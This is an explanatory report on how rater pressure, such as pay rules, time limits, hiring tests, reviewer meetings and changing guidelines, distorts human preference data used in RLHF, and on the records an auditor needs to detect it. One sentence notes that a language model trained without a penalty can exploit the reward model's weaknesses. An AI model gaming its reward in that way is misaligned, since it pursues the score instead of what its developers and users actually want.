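# Distortion in human preference data from rater pressure and constraints, and how to detect it

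## What preference data are meant to measure, and what counts as distortion

Human preference data are records of how people judge the output of an AI system, most often by choosing between two answers to the same request. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on these records so that the models produce more of what people chose. Most of the people who choose, called raters, work for pay under instructions, time limits and quality checks that a developer or data vendor sets. Those conditions can change their choices. If the conditions push many raters the same way, the raters' choices will be consistent with one another but still misrepresent what the wider public prefers.

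### How a choice becomes training

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a prompt and two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The preference label records only that choice, so nobody can tell from it whether the rater valued the right name, the caution or just the longer answer.

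Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work. Developers generally still reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen response is not necessarily good, since the rater only had to prefer it to the other one.

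Next comes the reward model, which gives any response a score. Engineers usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

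Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.20, because the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45 is 0.20. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show that a response is good in absolute terms.

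The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Both approaches use the same labels, so a consistent bias in the labels can affect the finished model in either case.

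### The assumption behind averaging

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that this procedure assumes each rater has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and combining raters' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. On this view, a label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, and collecting more labels corrects for the noise.

That is a fair approximation when one response is plainly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues grant. It is less reliable on questions of taste, politics or harm, where people may want different things or may form a preference on the spot. Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book. Economists can justify a single utility score for a person whose preferences obey certain axioms, but he argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during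 and after labelling and depend on framing. This seems too sweeping for a question like the one about the South African president, where most attentive raters would choose alike. But it is a reasonable worry about nearly everything that developers find hard to specify, which is what they collect preference data for.

### Three parts of the gap

Suppose a dataset compares warm answers with terse ones, and an auditor wants to know how far its labels stray from the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the data should represent. The raters who supplied the labels are the rater pool. They worked under production conditions: the actual pay, deadlines, instructions and checks. Neutral conditions are a comparison setting that removes the pressure under study and changes nothing else. With invented numbers, the picture might be this:

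| Whose choices, and under what conditions | Share choosing the warm answer |
|---|---|
| The labels in the dataset | 61% |
| The rater pool under production conditions, over endless labels | 62% |
| The rater pool under neutral conditions | 54% |
| The target population under neutral conditions | 50% |

The labels are 11 points too warm. Random error, the chance variation in which labels were collected, accounts for minus 1. Process distortion, the change that working conditions make to the same raters' answers, accounts for 8. The remaining 4 are a selection effect, which arises because the raters who were hired and kept are warmer than the population.

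Survey researchers make a similar distinction. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in research on online behaviour, follows Groves and colleagues in separating errors of measurement from errors of representation, which arise in the step from a sample to a population. It also reserves the word "bias" for systematic errors. Separating systematic from random error matters because collecting more data reduces only random error. In a share near 60%, the typical random error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 independent labels and about 0.15 with 100,000. The 12 points of systematic error in the invented case would be the same with either number of labels.

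Careless labelling counts as process distortion, even though the individual errors are random. If 70% of raters prefer A, and haste turns one label in five into a coin flip, the expected share preferring A falls to 66%. This pull towards 50% is systematic, and collecting more data does not remove it. A single working condition can also distort the data in two ways. For example, a check that dismisses raters who disagree with their supervisor changes who is in the pool, and may also teach the remaining raters to answer as the supervisor would.

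Removing inconsistent raters from a dataset can remove real differences in judgment along with error. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which raters score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Raters who scored similar prompts more consistently also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was therefore not symmetric noise around a common value. Part of the link may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter removes lenient raters along with confused ones, which introduces a selection effect. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would make a better reward model.

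If people build their preferences while answering, no answer is neutral in the sense of being free of all conditions. Process distortion is therefore always relative to a specific pressure, such as a deadline, a bonus or an instruction. Showing that a deadline changes the labels does not prove that the unhurried answers are the true ones. That requires a further argument, for instance that the people who will use the system read its answers at their own pace.

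### Why agreement is not enough

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Agreement, the rate at which two raters give the same label to the same item, is evidence only of reliability. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They point out that raters can agree because they misread the concept in the same way, share a faulty assumption or interpret an ambiguous instruction alike. Several interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect it. Ten researchers in North America are a small sample, and commercial rating firms may behave differently, but the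 incentive is plausible.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy reading of a hidden truth and divides the variation in labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the rater and a remainder. If all raters work under the same deadline and it makes them all favour short answers, the effect creates no differences between raters. It appears instead in the item part, where it looks like a real property of the responses.

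Low agreement does not prove that labels are invalid. If 55% of a population prefers A, two people drawn at random will agree only 50.5% of the time, and a faithful measurement should find that rate. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, therefore cannot be right about preferences when it opens with the claim that the consistency of human judgements determines the validity of datasets. The guide is more convincing when it warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability, since raters also agree by chance, and that disagreement is not merely noise.

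Asking the same rater again also checks reliability, but studies rarely report doing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research. This check has the same limit as agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading every time. A repeat test would find this rater consistent without revealing that the developer had meant something else.

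### Honest disagreement, and another use of the word

Raters who disagree may want different things. If one likes a blunt reply and another likes a gentle one, both labels are accurate. Removing a deadline or penalty helps distinguish this from process distortion, because honest disagreement remains when the pressure is gone. If the same raters change their answers, their earlier labels partly reflected the pressure.

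"Distortion" has a different meaning in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It refers to the welfare lost when a decision is based on how people rank the options instead of how strongly they prefer them. In an invented example, ten people vote honestly between A and B. Six slightly prefer A, with a utility of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The other four strongly prefer B, with a utility of 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. A wins the vote, but its average utility is 0.40 and B's is 0.66, so choosing B would have produced 1.65 times as much welfare.

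Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this idea to RLHF. They assume that users choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so users choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. The comparisons therefore contain some information about preference strength, but not enough to prevent distortion. RLHF fits one reward model to everybody, in effect serving what they call a "mythical" user. When each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method delivers, where β is a large number that measures how sharply choices follow utility. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about β. This distortion can occur even when raters are rested and their instructions are good, so better working conditions would not fix it. Developers would need to change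 how they combine labels or what they ask raters for.

### What the labels are for

Before calling anything a distortion, an auditor has to decide whether the labels should report what people prefer or apply a policy that the developer has written. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, adopt two terms for these aims from Röttger and colleagues. In descriptive labelling, raters use their own understanding of a word like "harmful", and their disagreements count as part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, raters follow detailed guidelines that fix one meaning, so a disagreement counts as a mistake or a gap in the guidelines.

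Developers have used preference data to measure both their own preferences and those of their raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both groups trained reward models on comparisons, but the comparisons alone don't show whose preferences they were meant to measure.

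*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In extension, which is the policy purpose, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In evidence, they provide information about a fact, such as a correct medicine dose, or about what a community thinks. In authority, they have some right to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Raters need to answer for themselves when they have this authority or when they are polled as members of a community. Questions of fact concern neither preference nor policy, because the answers are judged against the facts. Coyne concludes that agreement among raters is a sensible check for extension and questions of fact, but not when the aim is to learn a population's preferences.

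Many projects never say which purpose they have. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves raters to guess whether the company's view, the public's or their own should prevail. Different raters will guess differently, so an audit has no single target to test the labels against. He advises deciding whose view counts separately for each quality. Tone might be up to the developer, for example, and offensiveness a matter of community standards. An auditor can do the same even if the developer did not. The wording of the instructions is the best evidence of purpose, but Lambert notes that labs normally don't release it, so an outsider may have to judge the data against the developer's public claims.

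Whether a rule against flattery distorts preference data depends on what the data are meant to measure. Lambert counts sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth, among the biases that come from people themselves and that labelling criteria often miss. A developer therefore has reasonable grounds for telling raters to mark flattery down. Suppose a user shares a poem, and one response opens with lavish praise while the other goes straight to comments. Raters choose the response with praise 60% of the time without the rule and 25% of the time with it (both figures are invented).

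If the labels are meant to measure preferences, the rule has distorted them by 35 points, and the error would have been larger if more raters had followed it. If the labels are meant to reflect the policy, the 35-point shift is intended, and the auditor would instead examine the 25% who still chose the flattering response. Some of those raters overlooked the flattery. Others may have noticed it, marked the response down and still found it better, which the rule allows.

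Process distortion can still occur under the policy purpose, but the neutral conditions used for comparison keep the rule and remove something else, such as a pay penalty for each case of flattery a rater misses. If raters stopped marking down ordinary courtesy once the penalty was removed, the penalty would have been distorting how they applied the policy.

Raters who were given the rule had to mark flattery down whatever they thought of it, so their labels cannot show whether the target population would, on reflection, rather not be flattered. The developer might argue that it would, and that the rule therefore brings out what people really want. This may be true, but supporting it would take evidence from people without the rule, who might say a week later which reply had served them better. Without such evidence, the developer can say that the model follows company policy on flattery.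 If the developer says that people preferred the model's manner, it commits what Coyne calls misattribution.

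## Recording the conditions under which raters worked

An auditor's first job is to find out the conditions under which raters produced the labels. The dataset seldom records them. It holds the winning response and perhaps the rater's written reason, while the pay rule is in a contract, the deadline is in the rating software, and the instructions are in a document that somebody has since edited. It makes sense to request these records before analysing any labels, because logs and old versions of the instructions may not be kept after the project ends.

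Developers publish little about these conditions. Most of what outsiders know about them in 2025 and 2026 comes from raters who spoke to journalists or to a union, and from a few leaked documents. An auditor can use these accounts to decide what to ask for, but they do not establish that pressure changed any labels, because they include no comparison of labels made under different conditions.

The largest of these accounts is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably reach people with grievances more easily than contented ones, and the union was organising part of the same workforce. Respondents included content writers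 and safety evaluators as well as people who compare responses. Some figures also conflict, such as the share working as independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the industry as a whole. The report is better evidence that a practice exists, especially where workers at different vendors describe it.

### Rater identifiers and timestamps

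The other records are of little use unless an auditor can match them to individual labels. To allow this, the records need a code for each rater, which need not reveal a name, and the times at which the rater opened and submitted each item. An auditor can use the codes to measure how much of the variation in labels lies between raters, and to compare one rater's choices before and after a rule change. The auditor can also use the times to check whether quick judgements differ from slow ones, or whether judgements made early in a shift differ from those made late.

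Each rater's code should stay the same across projects and, if possible, across vendors. Some of the people AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed had worked on several platforms. If two vendors hire the same person under different codes, that person's labels will look like two independent opinions.

Some vendors collect far more detail than this. Outlier, the rating platform run by the data company Scale AI, monitors its workers with Hubstaff, a tool that takes screenshots of their browsers, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian investigation. An auditor doesn't need the screenshots, but a vendor that has them should also have a record of when people worked.

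### Vendors, hiring tests and dismissals

A record needs more than the vendor's name, because one project may involve several employers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, an agency called Crossing Hurdles recruits these raters and another firm, Mercor, pays them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some directly and others through at least seven subcontractors, on different terms. One estimate in The Nation (2025) puts Google's AI workforce at up to 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors.

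If the record includes each rater's employer and team, the auditor can compare vendors on the same items and check whether teammates' labels are unusually alike. Developers may not have this information. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report on data work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, recommends making supply chain transparency mandatory.

For hiring tests, the auditor needs the questions, the answers that counted as correct, the pass mark and the answers of people who failed. Comparing those answers with the answers of people who passed can show whether the test favored people with particular tastes. Vendors also screen applicants in other ways. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses applicants partly on their cadence and pacing, and reports Mercor's public claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of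 its talent pool. Such selective screening could leave a rater pool quite unlike the public even if every question is fair.

Dismissal records should list each suspension and removal with its date and reason. The reason matters because raters who lose work for disagreeing with a reviewer probably differ from other raters in their taste in chatbot replies, while those who lose it for complaining may not. The auditor should also ask whether the vendor kept the labels of the people it removed, since comparing these with the labels of raters who stayed gives an estimate of the selection effect. Removals seem common enough to matter. In the union survey, 31% of respondents reported a suspension, and 88% of those went unpaid while it lasted. Almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about pay, according to an AFP report reposted in *New Report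 by AFP* (Casilli, 2025).

### Pay and time allowed

Besides the hourly rate, the auditor needs to know whether raters earn by the hour or by the task, what brings a bonus or a deduction, and what happens when a task takes too long. One worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five paid minutes to review a video and were not paid for any time beyond that. Two Telus workers in the same report earned $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater who spends ten minutes on such a task earns $1.17, or $7 an hour. A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule, under which a task expired and the rater earned nothing for it if the timer ran out before they submitted.

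Rules like Outlier's can also cause missing data. If long items expire more often, the remaining labels will come disproportionately from short ones, so the auditor should ask for a log of expired and skipped tasks along with the finished ones. Of the survey respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time.

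Time limits can also change in the middle of a project. Varsha Bansal of the Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for an article that Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Six months into the job, one rater's limit shrank from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and she began to question the quality of her work. Reading two such responses takes roughly four minutes at an ordinary pace, so the shorter limit would mostly have reduced her time for checking. Her doubt is understandable, but it doesn't show whether her labels got worse.

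A contractor whom Bianet calls Victoria described similar conditions on a contract for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time for each task, raters got no pay for tasks that ran over, and the workforce tripled. This is a single pseudonymous account, though the pay rule resembles those the Telus and Outlier workers described.

Other raters report better terms. A freelance journalist told Nieman Lab that Outlier was an "incredibly helpful" source of income, that most projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour, and that most of the work came in 30-minute blocks. Punto Informatico reported that a Project Lily rater in North America earned more than $50 an hour. Terms vary so much, even on one platform, that an auditor cannot infer a missing pay rule from press reports. If the vendor supplies dated pay rules and time limits, the auditor can compare labels before and after each change and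 check whether submissions cluster just before the deadline.

### Instructions and the form of the task

A new instruction to raters can change what their labels mean. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters, who evaluated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, could skip any prompt that lay far outside their expertise. Google then reportedly told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note instead of skipping (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). After that, a label on a medical answer might come from someone who could judge only the answer's layout. Google replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format. That is a fair defence of a score for layout, but an auditor can interpret an overall preference only with the rater's note attached.

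Revising the guidelines can also change which label is correct. In April 2025 GlobalLogic circulated guidelines, seen by the Guardian, that allowed a model to repeat a user's hateful language but not to generate its own. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said that responses that were unacceptable the year before were now permissible. Google said that its hate speech policies had not changed. Even if Google is right, two raters working from different versions of the guidelines could label the same response differently while both following their instructions.

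An auditor should therefore ask for every dated version of the guidelines, along with any announcements or chat messages that amended them, and then compare labels from just before and just after each revision. There may be many revisions. A Project Lily rater said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A fact-checker in the union survey complained of three or four revisions back to back.

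The record should also describe exactly what raters did. According to Punto Informatico, a rater in Project Lily picks a task from a dashboard, reads the conversation and sums up in a sentence what the user wanted. The rater then compares four answers, names at least three ways in which they fit or break the intended behaviour, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Because raters choose their own tasks, two raters may differ because they picked different conversations. A log of the tasks on offer would help the auditor check this.

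International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI wants these raters to steer ChatGPT away from flattery, emojis and "AI-speak". The raters are therefore applying a company policy, and their scores cannot also be used to measure what people like. If a developer converts four scores into pairwise comparisons, the dataset may contain up to six labels from one person in one sitting. An auditor who has the original scores and task codes can avoid treating those labels as independent judgements.

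### Feedback from reviewers

Reviewers can change labels after raters submit them, or teach raters what to submit next time. Many raters seem unsure what reviewers want. In the union survey, only 14% called the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Telus graded one worker every week on quality-control tasks. Some vendors grade raters with golden questions, which have known or near-certain answers and are mixed into the ordinary work. The auditor needs these questions and their expected answers to check whether any test taste rather than fact.

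At GlobalLogic, when two raters disagreed about an item, they met to resolve it. One worker told the Guardian that in these meetings "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one person's account, and in other meetings one rater may simply have pointed out a mistake. To find out how often raters gave way and in which direction, an auditor needs each rater's first answer, the final answer and a record of who changed their answer. If the vendor kept only final labels, agreement will look high, and the auditor can't tell how much of it existed before the meeting.

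### AI tools and careless or hostile rating

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects had a workforce of more than 10,000. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

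It is hard to confirm that a rater used AI. The leaked rules bar reviewers who check other contractors from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and they must not tell raters what made them suspicious. A vendor's list of AI users is therefore a list of people whom reviewers suspected, and it probably includes a few who did not use AI but work fast and use many dashes. The auditor should still ask for the list, with the reasons for each suspicion, and can then test whether the flagged raters' choices correlate with a particular model's preferences.

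Some raters use AI because a supervisor tells them to. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini and move on. If he is right, Gemini's errors could affect how raters judge Gemini's own answers. The record should therefore cover the tools raters were allowed to use as well as the banned ones.

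A contractor who had worked for various AI companies gave Cox a more worrying account. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes this person as saying they would either "choose randomly or purposely choose the [worst] output". The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably true for one person. If 70% of raters prefer A and saboteurs reverse one label in 50, A's share falls only to 69.2%. But nobody has reported how many raters do this, and no vendor will have a list of them. An auditor with rater codes can at least look for people who keep picking answers that nearly everyone else rejects.

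### Distressing material

Raters may judge an ordinary item differently if they have just read something horrible. Sawyer told the Guardian that she went from occasionally moderating violent and sexual content to doing nothing else. She had ten minutes for each task and dozens of tasks a day, and she said this pressure had led to panic attacks. In the union survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign.

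The record should show the order in which each rater saw items and which items were distressing, so that an auditor can compare labels on ordinary items seen just after a distressing one with labels on ordinary items seen before it. It should also show who opted out of sensitive prompts. If the only raters who stay on those prompts are hardened to the material or desperate for the work, the labels come from a different group of raters than the labels on other prompts.

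### What the companies say

Company statements include hardly any of these records. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers' ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, pressure on GlobalLogic's raters would distort Google's measurements first and its training only indirectly. Automated rating may be one indirect route. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a WIRED report that, based on internal documents, GlobalLogic seemed to be using human raters to train a system that could rate responses automatically.

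In the AFP report that Casilli reposted, OpenAI said it takes appropriate action when a contractor breaches its terms. Mercor emphasises its experts' judgement and its investment in detecting misuse. Neither company gave a time limit, a pay rule for overruns or a count of dismissals in these statements. Both companies have customers to reassure, unions have members to win, and anonymous raters' accounts are hard to check. Leaked instructions are good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence that anyone followed them. Logs could settle many of these disputes. Timestamps, for example, would show how often raters reached a 15-minute limit.

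### A completed record

The table below shows an invented record for 40,000 comparisons between warm and terse replies. The developer wanted raters' own preferences rather than judgments based on a policy, so it asked which reply they would rather receive. Between March and June 2026, vendor A supplied 26,000 labels and vendor B supplied 14,000.

| Record | What the auditor received | What follows for the audit |
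|---|---|---|
| Vendor and team | A: employer and team for each rater. B: company name only | The vendors can be compared on 1,200 shared items; teams only within A |
| Rater codes | A: 310 stable codes. B: a new code for every session | B may have used 20 raters or 500 |
| Timestamps | A: opening and submission times. B: submission date | The auditor can test the effect of speed only in A |
| Hiring test | A: questions, expected answers and pass mark, but no failed applicants' answers. B: nothing | The auditor can read A's test for a leaning towards warmth but cannot measure whom it excluded |
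| Dismissals | A: 41 raters, with dates, reasons and labels. B: deleted the labels of those it removed | The auditor can compare removed and remaining raters only in A |
| Pay rule | A: hourly until 3 May, then per task. B: per task, rate withheld | A's change allows a before-and-after comparison |
| Time allowed | A: 8 minutes until 3 May, then 5. B: "flexible" | A's limit changed on the same day as its pay |
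| Instructions | Version 1 (March) and version 3 (June). Version 2 is missing, with no date | Any shift in April or May could come from version 2 |
| Reviewer feedback | A: final labels only, after meetings on disputed items. B: no reviews | A's agreement rate is not evidence of independent agreement |
| Tools | Both: contract bans AI. A: 9 of the 41 dismissals were for suspected use | Actual use is unknown in both |
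| Distressing material | None in this project. No record of raters' other work | Exposure elsewhere is unknown |

Suppose vendor A's raters chose the warm answer 58% of the time before 4 May and 64% from then on. The stable codes let the auditor repeat the comparison using only people who worked in both periods, which rules out a change in the rater pool as the cause. If the gap remains and the mix of items stayed the same, a change in working conditions probably affected the labels. The auditor still cannot tell whether the cause was the pay rule, the shorter limit or the missing instructions.

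Vendor B's labels make up 35% of the dataset, and the auditor can say very little about them. The auditor should record most of B's conditions as "unknown" rather than "none", and results from vendor A do not carry over to B. Some of the gaps may be easy to close. B's payroll records could show how many raters it had and perhaps link their sessions, and someone at the developer may still have version 2 of the instructions in an old email. But nobody can recover the answers A's raters gave before their meetings unless A kept a backup.

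## How hiring, instructions, pay and checks can produce agreement

Raters may agree because the better response is obvious, or because a vendor hired, taught or paid them to answer alike. The finished labels look the same either way. Much of this section is arithmetic or economic theory about how people respond to incentives. The few experiments with people show less than their headline results suggest.

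### Hiring raters who match a reference

To recruit about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers asked applicants to rank several model responses and flag sensitive text, then compared the answers with their own. They used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tests, alongside other criteria such as the quality of the applicant's own writing. They said they wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. Matching the researchers' rankings is weak evidence that an applicant is sensitive to different groups' preferences, and it would be a poor way to find people who represent the public.

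The researchers also hired raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's responses about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with each other slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters). Screening seems to have had little effect in that project. But if recruiting through the same vendors gave both groups the same leaning, the comparison could not detect it.

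A stricter test can raise agreement substantially without anyone changing an answer. In an invented example, 60% of applicants match the reference answer on 80% of items, and the other 40% match it on 50%. The pass mark is 8 out of 10, so about 68% of the larger group pass and 5.5% of the smaller group do. The vendor hires 43% of applicants, and about 95% of those hired come from the larger group. If each group's match rate is the same on every item, agreement between two randomly chosen raters rises from 56% among applicants to 66% among those hired.

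A longer test strengthens the effect. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, the larger group makes up over 99% of those hired. This is an improvement if the smaller group was guessing. But an applicant who matches the reference half the time may have read every response carefully and liked different things. If the test items are matters of taste, the vendor has removed a minority opinion from the data. This is a selection effect, though a quality manager would normally count it as an improvement.

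Screening is also a weak predictor of how hard people will work later. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) raise this problem in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* for online courses where students grade each other. Students may do their best on the screening assignments and then take less care over their classmates' homework. A vendor worried about this will want to keep checking raters after hiring them and to tie pay to the checks.

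### Paying raters to match each other

In the simplest check, which needs no answer key, the vendor pays a rater a bonus for matching the label of a randomly chosen colleague. Economists call this rule output agreement. Suppose a rater prefers response B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. The rater then has a 70% chance of earning the bonus by reporting A, compared with 30% by reporting B. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority of five colleagues, the chances are 84% and 16%.

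A rater who prefers A has no such conflict, because the honest answer also earns the bonus. The bonus therefore puts pressure only on raters who believe they are in the minority. The threat of losing work for disagreeing with colleagues would have a similar effect, with higher stakes.

Suppose that 55% of raters really prefer A, and that everyone knows A is the more popular choice. If 60% of labels simply follow the known majority and the other 40% are honest, the share choosing A is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.55, or 82%. The invented data now look much better on every usual measure:

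| | Honest labels | With 60% following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 55% | 82% |
| Agreement between two raters | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Difference between Bradley–Terry scores | 0.20 | 1.52 |

The winner is the same, but a reward model fitted to the second column would give a score difference more than seven times too large, making a slight preference look strong. Careless labelling would instead shrink the difference and lower agreement.

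Raters can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. If only 45% prefer A but everyone believes that most prefer A, the same 60% who follow the majority would raise A's share to 78%. Raters might pick up such a belief from examples in the guidelines, a reviewer's feedback or meetings on disputed items. Raters who have no idea which response is more popular cannot follow the majority, and an honest answer is as likely to match it as any other guess. The distortion should therefore be largest where the popular answer is easy to predict, such as in a choice between a long answer and a short one.

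### Monitoring raters when no answer is right

Two 2025 papers with several authors in common study the problem with a principal-agent model, economists' usual way to describe a party that pays for work but can't observe its quality. Here the principal is the AI company and the agent is the rater.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a rater treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When careful, the rater chooses A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A. Raising η takes the rater more effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The company wants η to be high but can't observe it, so it inspects n items and pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes a test. The rater knows this rule and chooses η in response.

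In the most familiar test, an expert labels the same items and the rater earns the bonus by agreeing with the expert often enough. If the expert chooses A with probability q, the probability that they agree on an item is:

P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

The formula shows why close calls are hard to monitor. When p and q are both 95%, c is 0.81, so a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. With about six such items, that gap is twice the typical random error. When p and q are both 55%, c is 0.01 and the careful rater agrees only 50.5% of the time, so the inspector would need about 40,000 items to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

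Real datasets lie between these extremes. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one on four preference datasets. On three of them, the test needed 100 to 500 inspected items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level, because most comparisons were close. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because its comparisons were clearer. The researchers gave the test the true preference probabilities, as estimated by reward models, so an actual inspector would do worse. A weekly check on a rater who labels 1,000 items a week would mean inspecting a few hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

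They recommend testing self-consistency instead. The company shows the rater some items twice and pays for giving the same label both times. This needs no expert, and a rater with unusual tastes can pass. If a fully careful rater gives the same label on 99% of repeats, one who is careful on 80% of items will do so on about 89%. That gap is much larger than the one an expert check produces on close calls. The advantage depends on how consistent careful raters are. The paper assumes values for this and varies them in its calculations.

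The form of the bonus also affects how much the company loses by not being able to see η directly. If the company pays the bonus for reaching a threshold, the rater has no reason to go far beyond the threshold and will ease off until just above it. An adequate rater may then miss the bonus even when the company inspects many items, and a rater who dislikes risk must be paid for bearing it. With a threshold bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of inspected items. Under linear pay, where each item that passes adds a little money, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 inspected items divides the loss by about 2.3 with a threshold bonus and by 4 with linear pay.

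These results concern effort alone. The rater in the model decides how often to be careful but always reports an honest preference. That leaves out the rater who works hard at guessing what the expert will say. Suppose an expert chooses the warmer response over the terser one on 70% of close calls. A rater with the same tastes who answers honestly will agree with the expert 58% of the time, because each sometimes chooses the terser response when the other does not. A rater who always chooses the warmer one will agree 70% of the time. Linear pay would reward that strategy on every inspected item.

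### Golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to tests that estimate a rater's carefulness from any kind of data. The rater gets the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The paper concludes that the test items, called golden questions, should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. The company can't tell a careful choice from a random one when the answers are uncertain, and raters who recognise the test items can save their effort for those. The paper suggests using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, since a small set is easier to game.

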